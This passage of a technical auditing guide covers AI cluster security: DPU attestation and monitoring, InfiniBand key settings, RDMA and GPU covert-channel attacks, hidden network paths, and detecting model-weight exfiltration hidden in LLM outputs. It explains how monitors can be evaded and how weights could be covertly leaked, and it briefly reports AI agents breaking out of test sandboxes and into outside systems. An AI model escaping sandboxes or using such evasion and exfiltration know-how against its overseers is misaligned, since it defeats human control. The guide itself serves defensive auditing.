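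All this information comes from the host's kernel, so a kernel rootkit, or a card that already has access to the kernel's memory, can falsify it. For a better test, the auditor puts a known value in a page of host memory that no driver has shared with the card, then uses software on the DPU to try to read it. If the card is confined, the read should fail and the host should log a fault. If the DPU returns the value, the IOMMU isn't confining the card, even if Linux reports that it is. A failed read is weaker evidence because an implant could fake the failure.

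The test also covers only the moment when the auditor runs it. Linux sets up the IOMMU partway through booting, and NVIDIA notes that the DPU and its BMC boot independently of each other after a power cycle. Unless the host's BIOS turns on the IOMMU earlier, a card that is ready before Linux sets it up may be able to change the host's memory, and Linux would have no log of the change.

### Attesting the cards

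Some network cards in use cannot produce a signed report of their firmware. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's attestation overview lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink6 switch chip. The list includes both kinds of network card in a DGX B300, but omits the older ConnectX-6 and BlueField-2 and the newer BlueField-4.

The listed devices use SPDM 1.1. Operators can write their own verifier, but it would still compare the card's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. The overview does not specify which parts of a card these measurements cover, so the auditor needs to get that information from the reference files or NVIDIA.

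For a ConnectX card, the firmware is most of what there is to check. A BlueField has more:

| Part of a BlueField card | Covered by NVIDIA's reference values? | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Device firmware | Yes | Signed report |
| Bootloader and Linux kernel | The overview does not say | Secure boot state; comparison of the stored files with approved copies |
| Programs, containers and accounts | Probably not, since the operator chooses them | The same checks as on a host, run on the card |
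| Packet-forwarding rules | Probably not, for the same reason | Comparison with the declared rules and with other cards |
| The card's BMC | Needs separate confirmation | The same checks as on the server's main BMC |

A card with genuine firmware could therefore pass attestation while its Linux system runs a backdoor. It could also pass if an intruder has added a rule that copies some packets to another address, which requires no unauthorised program.

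NVIDIA's *secure boot* page gives `mokutil --sb-state` as the command for checking UEFI secure boot on the card. It is easy to run on every card, but results can differ between cards for innocent reasons. For example, a known problem causes secure boot to turn off when a public key is deleted while the Redfish management interface is on. The command does not help detect a bootkit like Lyakhov and Michael's, because it runs on the system that the bootkit controls.

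A card may also not be running the software that an administrator last sent to it. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes an update that fails if the administrator sends a second software image to the card before the first has become active. The auditor should therefore read the running version rather than rely on the record of what an administrator sent.

The strongest check of a card's stored software is still to read it externally. The auditor removes the card or starts it from a trusted image, and then copies its storage. This takes the server out of use, so it suits a sample of cards or a card that has already failed another test.

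Some operators trust the DPU to check everything else. Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot* describes a product that uses the BlueField-3 as the root of trust for the whole server. The card validates the host's firmware, operating system image and network settings before the host may join the cluster. Armada says the card's boot process stays protected even if someone has compromised the host's firmware. Even so, the card's checks on the host can be worthless if someone has compromised the card.

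### Inspecting the host from the card

The same access that makes a DPU dangerous also makes it useful to an auditor, especially on servers with no hypervisor. Inspecting a kernel by DMA predates AI clusters. *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) describes Copilot, which read the kernel's memory over the PCI bus and sent the results to a second machine.

DOCA Argus is NVIDIA's version for BlueField cards. NVIDIA explains how it works:

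1. It identifies the version of the Linux kernel running on the host.
2. It uses a map for that version to find the kernel's records of processes, threads and connections.
3. It copies small parts of memory that contain those records.
4. It compares what is running with a list of what should be running, including SHA-256 hashes, command-line arguments and network connections.
5. It raises an alert for differences, such as an unknown program or library, or a shell that connects out to another machine.

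The method suits AI clusters, where many nodes run copies of the same container. It is also fast because it reads only small parts of memory. A BlueField-3's PCIe 5.0 connection can carry at most about 64 GB/s in each direction, so copying 2 TB of host memory would take at least 31 seconds.

Like RealmEye, Argus should find processes that LinkPro, VoidLink or Singularity has hidden. It should also detect a BPFDoor process that isn't on the approved list, even while the backdoor is dormant. NVIDIA's description does not mention checks for unauthorised kernel modules, eBPF programs or ftrace hooks, so Argus might miss a rootkit that has no process. It would probably also miss altered model weights, because NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says that Argus takes information only from the kernel's structures, and model weights are not stored there.

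The 2016 survey lists problems that apply to any monitor of this kind. DMA can't lock kernel records, so they may change during a read, as in any memory capture from a running machine. A monitor can also miss processes that start and end between scans. If it scanned every 10 seconds, a process that ran for half a second would have only a 5% chance of being running during a scan. This matters less for a dormant implant that keeps a process running for months.

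An intruder who controls the host's kernel may also be able to interfere with the reads, because the kernel writes the IOMMU's tables. The intruder could block the DPU's reads, which an operator should notice, or in theory redirect them to a clean copy of the records. NVIDIA's statement that attackers cannot tamper with security functions on the card is therefore too strong if it also covers the data those functions receive.

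### Published results for Argus

NVIDIA's main published figure for Argus is its detection speed. Evertiq's *NVIDIA brings cybersecurity to every AI factory* (2025) reported that Argus detected threats up to 1,000 times faster than existing products that don't install software on the host. NVIDIA (2026) repeated the figure in a press release for the BlueField-4, but neither account names the products or the test. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a trial against known rootkits. Without these, an operator can't tell how strongly a week without alerts suggests that there was no intrusion.

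The 2025 announcement also called Argus invisible to attackers. An intruder with root access may not see the program itself, but can see that the server has a BlueField card and can often see settings that Argus needs.

Operators could test Argus themselves by starting a harmless program that is not on the approved list, hiding it with a test rootkit on an isolated node and recording whether Argus reports it. Repeating this with different rootkits would give a rough detection rate, and running normal jobs would give a false-alarm rate. The test should use the same kernel and settings as the real cluster, because Argus may not work with every configuration. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation*, version 3.0 worked only on x86 processors and with four-level paging, one of two ways Linux can organise its memory tables. NVIDIA now says that Argus also supports Arm processors.

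### The platform announced in September 2026

On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, after several AI companies reported that their agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks) had broken out of test environments. According to NVIDIA (2026), the platform consists of OpenShell, which runs the agents in sandboxes on the host, and Sentry, which watches them from a BlueField-4 on the node's only path to the model.

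Sentry combines Argus with a new program called DOCA Tower. NVIDIA (2026) says Tower receives the agent's network traffic, decrypts it and checks each request against the operator's rules. Sentry can then combine the request with what Argus has found in memory. For example, it might refuse a request because the container that sent it has the wrong hash. NVIDIA says the card can isolate an agent within milliseconds and keeps records that software on the host can't alter.

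For an auditor, Sentry's main addition is control over traffic. Copilot and similar monitors could detect a rootkit but not stop it, whereas Sentry can cut off a suspicious program because the program's traffic has to pass through the card. The same rules would apply to a backdoor that connects out from an agent's container, as long as its traffic went through the card.

Other routes may not have this protection. The eight ConnectX cards in a DGX B300 carry the back-end fabric's traffic, which does not have to pass through a BlueField. Sentry also needs the BlueField-4, so it cannot run on existing servers with the BlueField-3, though those can run Argus.

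NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano said the company's security platform could have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 if OpenAI had used it in its tests. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026) also quotes Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who called the platform a step in the right direction but said it was hard to write a policy that gives an agent only the access it needs. The same difficulty applies to finding implants, because an overly permissive rule will also let an intruder's traffic through.

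### Checking the DPU before trusting it

Argus reads the host's memory using the same kind of access that Eclypsium used in its attack. NVIDIA's *DOCA Platform Framework (DPF) Documentation v25.7.0* tells operators of virtualised hosts to turn on the IOMMU but set it to passthrough. A guide by the security company Illumio also tells operators to enable passthrough before using Argus. NVIDIA responded to the October demonstration by saying that memory access protections can block the attack, but on these hosts Argus, NVIDIA's own monitoring product, requires a weaker setting for the IOMMU, the most important of those protections.

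The `iommu=pt` setting also applies to the whole host, so every other card that the host uses gets the same access. Linux can set the mode for one group of devices at a time while no driver is using them, so an operator could try giving passthrough only to the DPU and keeping translation for the other cards. NVIDIA's instructions don't describe this arrangement, so it needs testing first.

The hardware protections of confidential virtual machines normally keep devices out of private memory. This should block an implant on the card, but it should also block Argus, so the operator would have to rely on attestation and on software inside the virtual machine instead.

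Sentry makes the card even more valuable to an intruder. Since Tower decrypts traffic, an implant on the DPU might be able to read users' questions and the model's answers, and change the records of both. The German technology site Hardwareluxx also points out, in *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA"), that one company supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. If NVIDIA's signing keys or build systems were compromised, the GPU, the DPU and the reference values for both could all be affected.

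The DPU therefore needs its own audit before anyone relies on its reports about the host. The auditor should request a signed firmware report through a verifier outside the server, then check the card's Linux system, forwarding rules and BMC. The auditor can also compare the card's packet counts with independent counts from another company's network switches. If a switch port has received 10,000 packets from a card and the card's records show only 9,900, the auditor needs to explain the other 100. They may be harmless control messages that the card sends by itself, so it helps to measure the normal difference on a clean node first.

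## InfiniBand, RDMA Ethernet and NVLink

A switch's packet counts can help an auditor check a network card or DPU. These counts matter even more on the networks between GPUs, because the host records very little of that traffic. Between servers, most of it uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which on Ethernet is usually RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

### Following one transfer

Suppose that a program on server A writes data into the memory of server B. Xing, Hsu and colleagues, in *Bedrock*, describe how this works over RoCE:

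1. A program on B registers a block of memory with B's network card. This produces an rkey, a number that a remote computer must present to use the block.
2. The two programs exchange the rkey, the block's address and the numbers of their queue pairs (the RDMA equivalent of a connection). Standard libraries do this over unencrypted TCP.
3. The program on A places a write request in its card's queue. The card reads the data directly from A's memory and sends it in UDP packets.
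4. B's card checks the queue pair number, the rkey and the address, then writes the data to memory. If a check fails, it drops the packet without notifying the program.

Steps 3 and 4 bypass both kernels and B's processor, which removes most of what an auditor would normally read on B:

| Where the auditor looks | Ordinary TCP transfer | RDMA write |
|---|---|---|
| Packet capture with tcpdump | Every packet | The setup in step 2 |
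| Host firewall | Can block any packet | Can block only the setup |
| Connection table (`ss`) | The connection and its owner | The setup connection, while it stays open |
| Log of the receiving program | Whatever the program records | No entry for the write |

*Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* calls the result "unauditable data-accesses". On InfiniBand, even the connection setup may be missing from these records, because two machines can arrange it with InfiniBand's own management messages.

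The kernel does normally help create queue pairs and register memory, so the Linux commands `rdma resource show qp` and `rdma resource show mr` can list both, usually with the process that owns them. The auditor should be able to explain every owner, as with packet sockets. An implant could register a small block of memory and wait for a remote machine to change a value in it. `ss -0pb` would not reveal this trigger, but the list of registered memory should include the block, unless a kernel rootkit hides it.

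### Why nobody records everything

A cluster of 128 servers with eight 400 Gb/s ports each can send

128 × 8 × 400 Gb/s = 409.6 Tb/s

or 51.2 TB every second. One hour at full speed would fill 184 PB of storage. Keeping only the headers helps less than it might seem. If each packet carries 4,096 bytes of data, the cluster sends 12.5 billion packets a second, and storing 64 bytes of each would take 2.9 PB an hour.

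Auditors therefore rely on counters, samples and configuration. If the switches record one packet in every 10,000, they would record about 24,000 of the roughly 244 million packets needed to copy a 1 TB model. A 10 MB file needs only 2,441 packets, so the chance of recording at least one is 22%. For a single trigger packet, the chance is 0.01%.

Counters include every packet but give only totals. A thief who spreads the 1 TB over 30 days sends about 3.1 Mb/s, less than 0.001% of one port's capacity, so the total would look normal. Samples are more useful here because they show which machines communicated. The auditor can compare them with the job scheduler's records and investigate any two servers that exchanged data without sharing a job.

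Sampling is easiest on RoCE. As *The Life of a Token* explains, RoCE v2 puts RDMA traffic inside UDP/IP packets, which standard tools can inspect. On a plain IPv4 network, the first 70 bytes of a write contain the network addresses, queue pair number, rkey and memory address. But in a long write, only the first packet carries the rkey and memory address. A 1 MiB write takes 256 packets, so most samples would show which endpoints were communicating but not which memory they used.

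The operator can also have an Ethernet switch mirror a port (copy its traffic to a monitor). A 400 Gb/s port carries up to 800 Gb/s across both directions, so one monitor port of the same speed can't receive all of it. Mirroring is practical for one or two suspect servers but not for all 1,024 ports.

Xing and colleagues use programmable switches to log memory accesses and reject packets that come from the wrong place in the network. Their system works only with RoCE and depends on the switches being uncompromised. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) presents an RDMA design for programmable network cards that inspects packets on the card instead. An implant in the card's firmware might be able to avoid that inspection.

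### How InfiniBand is controlled

An InfiniBand network has a central controller, the subnet manager. It finds every device, assigns addresses, sets the routes and keeps checking for changes. Someone who takes control of it could map the whole network, connect a server to another customer's machines, reroute traffic, shut down a port or give the auditor a false map.

NVIDIA's *Security Overview and Guidelines* for InfiniBand describes the keys that protect this system. A management key (M_Key) prevents anyone but the subnet manager from changing a device's settings. Partition keys (P_Keys) determine which ports can exchange data, much as virtual networks do on Ethernet. The SM_Key protects the handover from one subnet manager to another, and the SA_Key protects changes to the manager's records.

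These keys work like passwords, so anyone who learns one can use it. They don't encrypt anything. NVIDIA's guidelines state that the keys are not involved in cryptographic operations, although a 2026 NVIDIA announcement says that customers on one fabric are "cryptographically and logically separated". The separation depends on cards and switches comparing numbers correctly.

A partition key has 16 bits. The last 15 identify the partition, and the first shows whether the port is a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate if they belong to the same partition and at least one is a full member. The values 0xFFFF and 0x7FFF therefore both refer to the default partition, the first for full members and the second for limited ones.

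All devices normally belong to the default partition so that they can reach the subnet manager. One bit sets whether a server is a limited or full member, and a mistake in that bit can undo the isolation between customers. Limited members can communicate with the manager but not with each other. If the servers are full members, the default partition connects every customer, even if each customer also has a private partition.

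The network card checks partition keys, and the switch it connects to also checks them if the operator has turned this on. The auditor should confirm that the switch's check is on, because a card with altered firmware may ignore its own partition key table.

Subnet management packets are exempt from partition checks, which makes the M_Key important. At protection level 0, a device answers queries from anyone and reveals its M_Key. Level 1 hides the key but still allows other queries, and level 2 requires the key for everything. If a device receives a wrong key and the subnet manager does not respond within a time limit, the device stops enforcing its key. This is meant to let a new manager take over after a failure. A bad M_Key alert followed by a subnet manager outage therefore needs urgent investigation.

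These are the main settings to check, with the values that NVIDIA recommends:

| Setting | Recommended value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `default_membership` | `limited` | Stops servers from communicating through the default partition |
| `m_key_per_port` | `true` | Gives each port its own management key |
| `m_key_protection_level` | 2 | Blocks queries without the key |
| `sa_key` and `sm_key` | Random values | Protect the manager's records and its handover |
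| `allowed_sm_guids` | 0, or a list of approved managers | Prevents an unknown manager from taking over |
| `periodic_key_update` | 1,440 minutes | Changes the management keys daily |
| `SM_DISABLE`, on ordinary servers | 1 | Stops a server from sending or receiving subnet management packets |

A customer with root access can reverse the last setting unless the operator also turns on Secure Host. The configuration files show only the requested settings, so the auditor should also read the partition table from each port. The auditor can also run `ibnetdiscover`, a standard mapping tool, from an ordinary server. The tool should fail if the last setting is working.

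### Comparing the declared network with the real one

The operator can give the subnet manager a file that lists every link in the network. Each entry contains a switch port, the device and port that should be at the other end, the type of device and whether the link should be active. The manager compares the network with this file each time it checks for changes. It reports any device that is not in the file and leaves that device unconfigured.

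Without the file, the manager depends on what the devices report about themselves. Each device stores a 64-bit identifier in its flash memory, and a compromised card could report another card's identifier or identify itself as a switch. The manager isolates devices with duplicate identifiers, so an intruder could use a copied one to disconnect the genuine card. The file ties each identifier to a particular port, so the manager can detect a copy connected anywhere else. Detecting altered firmware on the right card in the right port requires attestation, because the file doesn't reveal it.

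For the 128-server cluster, a common two-level design with 64-port switches would need 48 switches and 2,048 links. A script can compare that many entries in seconds, but someone has to update the file whenever a technician moves a cable.

A compromised manager can report that everything matches, so the auditor shouldn't rely only on its comparison. For a cross-view comparison, the auditor can check the manager's map against a second one, made with `ibnetdiscover` from a clean machine that has the necessary keys, or against the switches' own records, read through their management ports.

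### How often providers leave keys unset

The best public evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a research company that rates GPU cloud providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes a round of tests on 32 clusters from 25 providers and reports two failures involving InfiniBand keys.

In one cluster, the provider had created a private partition but left the default one active and had not set the SA_Key correctly. The testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers. In the other cluster, the provider had set no M_Key and had made the testers' servers full members of the default partition. The testers could find 80 nodes on the network, but a test message between their own four servers failed. This provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before it was ready for production.

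Both tests used only standard diagnostic tools, which one provider had already installed on the login node. Any customer could have run the tests, and an auditor can repeat them from a customer account.

These cases aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because Nanos and colleagues don't say how many of the 32 clusters used InfiniBand, and one of the two failures appears to come from a test in November 2025, before this round began. NVIDIA says that InfiniBand's security features "remain underutilized", but gives no figure.

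NVIDIA made that comment while announcing security profiles that apply the settings automatically. The auditor should ask which profile a provider uses, because the "Bare Metal Cloud" profile sets up partitions, but only "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" adds full protection for the management keys. The same software can score the network's security, but it relies on its own configuration and logs, so an intruder who controls the management server might be able to falsify the score.

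### Attacks on RDMA connections

Even when partitions are configured correctly, the connections within them are still open to attack. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) bypassed several of RDMA's built-in protections. They found ten vulnerabilities and implemented six attacks, according to Taranov's slides (2021).

In Xing and colleagues' summary, the main problem is that an attacker can predict the numbers that protect a connection. Network cards assigned queue pair numbers in order and generated rkeys in recognisable patterns. Each packet also carries a 24-bit sequence number, but an attacker could try all of its roughly 16.8 million possible values in 10 seconds on a card from Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, or in 23 seconds on one from Broadcom.

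*NeVerMore* (2022) found that an attacker on the same machine as the victim could insert packets into an RDMA connection without administrator rights. InfiniBand packets identify the destination queue pair but not the one that sent them, so the receiving card can't tell which local program a packet came from. The attack worked on both InfiniBand and RoCE, even when RoCE traffic was encrypted with IPsec, because IPsec protects data between machines and the attacker is already on one of them.

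An intruder on one server might be able to use RDMA to change another server's memory without running any code there. The attack reaches only memory that a program has registered for remote access. That memory should not include the kernel's own code, but with GPUDirect RDMA it can include GPU memory that holds model weights. The auditor should look for registered blocks that are larger than the job needs or that allow remote writes for no clear reason.

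Guessing may also leave evidence, because InfiniBand hardware drops packets with unexpected values and records the error. A sudden rise in these errors could be a sign of an attack, but faults and lost packets can also cause them, so the auditor needs to know the normal error rate.

Published defences include changing the packet format and encrypting RDMA traffic. Slides published by the OpenFabrics Alliance also recommend that applications authenticate each other instead of relying on RDMA's protections. Later work such as *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) deals with attacks that use up a shared card's resources. These attacks can slow other customers but don't give an intruder hidden access.

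### What an auditor can see on NVLink

NVLink connections run directly between GPUs or through NVSwitch chips, so an ordinary network monitor has nowhere to connect. The auditor cannot mirror this traffic as they could on a RoCE port, and mostly depends on counters in the GPUs.

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) examined 14 of these counters. They ran their own NVLink transfer while Blender, a 3D rendering program, used the same link. The "user" counters included only their own data, but the "total" counters also included Blender's. An auditor could use this difference to look for undeclared traffic. If a test program moves 10 GB and the total counter rises by 12 GB, something else has moved 2 GB.

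The total doesn't identify the other program, and a privileged intruder can forge it, like other GPU counters. Operators may also have limited who can read the NVLink counters, because customers can use them to spy on one another. On Google Cloud, Zhang and colleagues used the counters to identify which 3D character a program in another virtual machine was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%.

### Covert channels between GPUs

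A covert channel lets two programs communicate through something not designed to carry messages. The sender usually slows down a shared part of the hardware to send a 1 and leaves it alone to send a 0, while the receiver measures the delay.

In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) built a covert channel using the cache of a GPU at the other end of an NVLink connection. The receiver fills part of the cache with its own data. The sender either pushes that data out or leaves it there, and the receiver then times how long it takes to read the data again. The attack needed only ordinary user rights.

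*Beyond the Bridge* (2024) used traffic on the NVLink connection itself as a covert channel. A measurement took about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was quiet and 68,000 when the sender was using it. Zhang and colleagues built a faster version.

Two newer channels don't need NVLink. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, sent data between two programs that shared one GPU through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). The programs competed for the hardware that looks up data in the GPU's caches. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used two GPUs with no NVLink between them. The sender wrote to many pages of the host's memory, which slowed the receiver's reads.

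| Hardware | Shared part | Speed | Error rate | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two P100 GPUs in a DGX-1 | Remote GPU's cache, over NVLink | 3.95 MB/s | 1.3% | 2.9 days |
| Two V100 GPUs | NVLink (2024) | 45.5 kb/s | 3.22% | 5.6 years |
| Two GPUs, in work on P100 and V100 systems | NVLink (2025) | 70.59 kb/s | 4.78% | 3.6 years |
| One H100 | Cache lookup hardware | 44.0 Mb/s | Below 1% | 2.1 days |
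| Two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | Host memory | 20 bit/s | Near zero | About 12,700 years |

The last column is a simple calculation from the speeds and ignores the extra data needed to correct errors. Only two of the channels are fast enough for stealing a large model, and the one on the H100 reaches 44.0 Mb/s only when the sender and receiver both run on every part of the GPU. Even the slowest could send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 seconds.

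A covert channel between programs on the same server gets data out of the cluster only if the receiving program can reach the outside. It is useful to an intruder when the program that has the secret can't. If one organisation's job is using the whole server, its programs can normally exchange data through files or NVLink, so a covert channel adds little. The risk is greater where a provider puts several customers on one server and some of them have internet access.

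In that case, the simplest defence is to give each customer a whole server. MIG should also block the channel that Han and Talbot found, because it gives each customer separate processing units on the GPU. Song and colleagues nearly eliminated their signal by placing the two customers on separate memory controllers. Turning off the IOMMU also removed it, but that would expose host memory to the network cards, and the channel carries only 20 bits per second.

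The NVLink results come from old hardware. Zhang and colleagues did not test the third generation of NVLink or the NVSwitch chips found in newer servers such as the DGX B300. Similar channels may exist there, but the measured speeds and error rates may not apply.

### Switches, optical modules and cables

An implant in a switch's firmware or operating system could copy traffic to another port, ignore partition keys or falsify the counters and samples the auditor relies on. The auditor should check a switch's software, accounts and settings much as they would a server's.

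NVIDIA's attestation overview covers the NVLink6 switch chip but not Quantum InfiniBand switches, Spectrum Ethernet switches or the older NVSwitch chips in a DGX B300. The switches it omits may have other protections, such as secure boot, so the operator should ask NVIDIA what signed evidence each model can provide. If a model can't provide any, the auditor has to compare its software with an approved copy, preferably through an external read.

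The switch's neighbours provide an independent check. If the cards and switches around it have sent it 100 TB and received 103 TB from it, the extra 3 TB needs an explanation. The cause may be harmless, because a switch can copy a packet to several destinations. NVIDIA's SHARP feature lets InfiniBand switches combine data from several GPUs, so less comes out than went in. The auditor should run this comparison with a test job that uses neither feature.

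Optical modules, which convert electrical signals to light, usually contain a small controller with its own firmware. NVIDIA's attestation overview doesn't cover the modules or the cables. If every link in the 128-server example were optical, the network would have 4,096 modules. A module reports its maker and serial number, but someone with the right equipment can often rewrite both, so a matching serial number doesn't prove that a module is genuine. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an implant in an optical module.

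A passive tap on a fibre has no network identity, so neither `ibnetdiscover` nor the subnet manager can find it. RDMA headers and data normally travel unencrypted, so a tap could copy both. A tap that diverts 10% of the light reduces the received signal by about 0.46 decibels. The auditor could look for this loss by comparing the optical module's current received-power reading with one from installation. A dirty connector can cause a similar loss, so someone would still have to inspect the cable.

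## Finding network paths that should not exist

A hidden path is a working connection that is not in a cluster's approved design. Intruders create some, and technicians leave others by forgetting to remove temporary links. Either kind can let a trigger packet in or stolen data out. Incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 showed that supposedly isolated environments could reach outside systems, so an auditor should test isolation rather than rely on a diagram.

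### Kinds of hidden path

| Path | How it arises | Where the auditor can find it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC on the host's network port | A setting makes the BMC share the server's cable | Two hardware addresses on one switch port |
| Internal network link between host and BMC | The server maker builds it in | Network interfaces on the host |
| Serial console, or remote keyboard and screen | Administrators connect it for emergencies | Cable inspection; scans of the management network |
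| Tunnel through a permitted service | A program hides data in name lookups, time requests or log uploads | Records of that service's traffic |
| Maintenance link | A supplier needs remote access to cooling, power or storage equipment | Contracts, cabling and firewall rules |
| Wireless or cellular device | Someone plugs it in, or a supplier builds it in | Physical inspection; radio surveys |

Moore found that one IPMI command can move a BMC to the host's network port without any change to the cabling. The switch port's access rules then apply to the BMC too, although the cluster operator wrote them for the server. Dell, Lenovo and Cisco require an administrator account to run the command, but Huawei accepts a lower-level operator account.

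The internal link uses network addresses that begin with 169.254, and its traffic never reaches a switch. A serial console is also invisible to the switches. Some operators connect many serial ports to one console server, which offers a login prompt for each machine. Moore's internet scan found 6,345 console servers and 707 devices that provide a remote keyboard and screen.

Tunnels are harder to find because they use connections that the design allows. A compute node may have no internet access but still be able to look up names through the cluster's DNS server. A program on the node can encode stolen data as a string of letters and look up that string as a name under a domain the intruder owns. The DNS server has no record of the name, so it forwards the request to the intruder's server, which can send back a command in its reply.

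A DNS name can have at most 253 characters. If 200 of them carry 5 bits each, one lookup can carry 125 bytes out of the cluster, which is enough for an encryption key. Sending a 1 TB model would take eight billion lookups, which an operator who logs DNS queries should notice. A stronger defence is to let compute nodes look up only approved names.

### Comparing the design with the real network

The auditor can treat the network as a graph, in which each device is a point and each connection is a line between two points. The approved graph comes from the design documents, cable plans and firewall rules. To build the real one, the auditor combines several sources, because each has gaps:

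| Source | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Switch address tables | Hardware addresses seen on each port | Quiet devices, since entries often expire after a few minutes |
| Neighbour tables | Devices that have identified themselves to the equipment next to them | Devices that send no identification or a false one |
| Address records | Which device received which network address | Devices with a manually chosen address |
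| Cabling | Physical links, including serial ones | Paths that exist only because of a setting |
| Active probes | Connections that work at that moment | Links that are down during the test; implants that wait for a trigger packet |

Neighbour tables and address records also help match each BMC to its server. Moore's team did this from the internet for 2,758 of 87,735 controllers and needed a valid login for only four. An operator with access to its own switches should be able to match far more.

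The auditor has to run the probes from every network segment, because a firewall may allow connections in one direction but not the other. A cluster with six segments needs 6 × 5 = 30 tests.

Here is a small invented cluster with seven devices. The design requires the operator to switch off the internal links between servers and BMCs.

| Connection | Approved | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Internet gateway – login node | Yes | Yes |
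| Login node – server 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Login node – server 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Server 1 – server 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator's computer – BMC 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Administrator's computer – BMC 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Server 2 – BMC 2 | **No** | **Yes** |

The switch tables and cable plan match the design, so the auditor finds the extra connection only by logging in to server 2, where a network interface has a 169.254 address and BMC 2's web page loads.

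The approved graph has two separate parts, one with four devices and one with three, so 6 + 3 = 9 pairs of devices have a route between them, either directly or through other devices. The extra connection joins the two parts, so all 21 pairs now have a route. An intruder who can take over each device along the way could get from the internet gateway to BMC 1, even though nobody changed BMC 1.

The auditor needs an explanation for every difference between the network's design and its actual connections. If an unexpected connection is legitimate, the operator should add it to the design with an owner's name and, for temporary links, an end date. If nobody can explain it, the auditor should save the memory and logs of the devices at both ends before anyone disconnects them. Missing connections also need an explanation, because someone may have moved the cable to another port.

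O'Gara and colleagues suggest building part of this check into the hardware by encrypting the links between AI chips and other components. The encryption could also limit how many chips someone can connect.

### Measuring traffic at the boundary

The graph comparison won't reveal a DNS tunnel, because the connection between the node and the DNS server is approved. The auditor also has to measure the traffic on approved connections.

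A passive tap splits the light in an optical fibre and sends part of it to a monitor. It runs no software and, unlike a mirrored switch port, doesn't depend on the switch's settings. An active tap receives each packet and sends it on, so it can block or alter traffic, but a fault in the tap can cut the link. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that copper cables need active equipment because their signals can't be split passively.

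Flow accounting turns the captured traffic into one record per connection, with the addresses, times and number of bytes. The auditor compares the destinations with the declared list and the byte totals with the switches' counters. If the tap recorded less than the switches sent towards the boundary, the missing data either was lost or took another route. These comparisons work even if the traffic is encrypted.

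The operator can also set an egress budget, a limit on how much data may leave. A 1 TB model is 8 trillion bits, so at 1 Mb/s it would take

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds

or about 93 days. The limit must cover the whole cluster, since an intruder can send a different piece of the model from each server:

| Total rate leaving the cluster | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 576 Mb/s (1 Mb/s from each of 576 servers) | 3.9 hours |
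| 10 Mb/s | 9.3 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days |
| 254 kb/s | 1 year |

An intruder could halve these times by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8, at some cost to the model's quality.

Such a budget is realistic for some training clusters but not for a busy inference cluster. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs serving a chatbot would produce 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. With about 250 bytes of data and formatting per token, that is 0.77 Gb/s of legitimate traffic. An intruder using all of it could send 1 TB in less than three hours.

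An egress budget also doesn't stop a trigger packet from entering, and it has little effect on short outgoing messages. A 100-byte command can leave in less than a millisecond at 1 Mb/s. To block such a command, the operator has to restrict where traffic can go as well as how much can leave.

### Data hidden in a model's answers

An intruder who controls an inference server can hide data in its answers by choosing between tokens that would both look natural. Each choice between two tokens can carry one bit. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to limit this:

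1. A trusted log records each prompt, each answer and the random seed for choosing tokens.
2. A separate server takes a secret random sample of the answers.
3. It uses the same model and seed to calculate which token should appear at each position.
4. It measures how plausible any differences are and flags the suspicious ones.

Small rounding differences on GPUs can change which token the model chooses. Rinberg and colleagues found that this uncertainty affected about 2% of tokens, and an intruder can hide data there. If GPUs always gave identical results, any change the intruder made to an answer would risk detection. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it because the server can process all the tokens in one pass.

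They tested the method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, the time needed to steal a 1 TB model rises from about one day to more than 200 days. The paper gives the daily traffic as "1000Gb", which normally means gigabits, but the calculation works only if the unit is gigabytes.

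The paper is also inconsistent about its false alarm rate, which is below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to individual tokens, the first figure allows up to 10,000 false alarms per million tokens and the second allows 100.

The limit holds only if the log and the checking server are trustworthy, the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check, and every answer belongs to a real prompt. The answers must also be the only way for data to leave the cluster, so an undeclared modem would make the limit meaningless.

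Because the limit is a percentage, larger clusters can still leak a lot. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, convert it to about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that gives

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 Mb/s

which is enough to send 1 TB in under three days. This is a worst case, with every GPU fully busy and the intruder in control of every answer.

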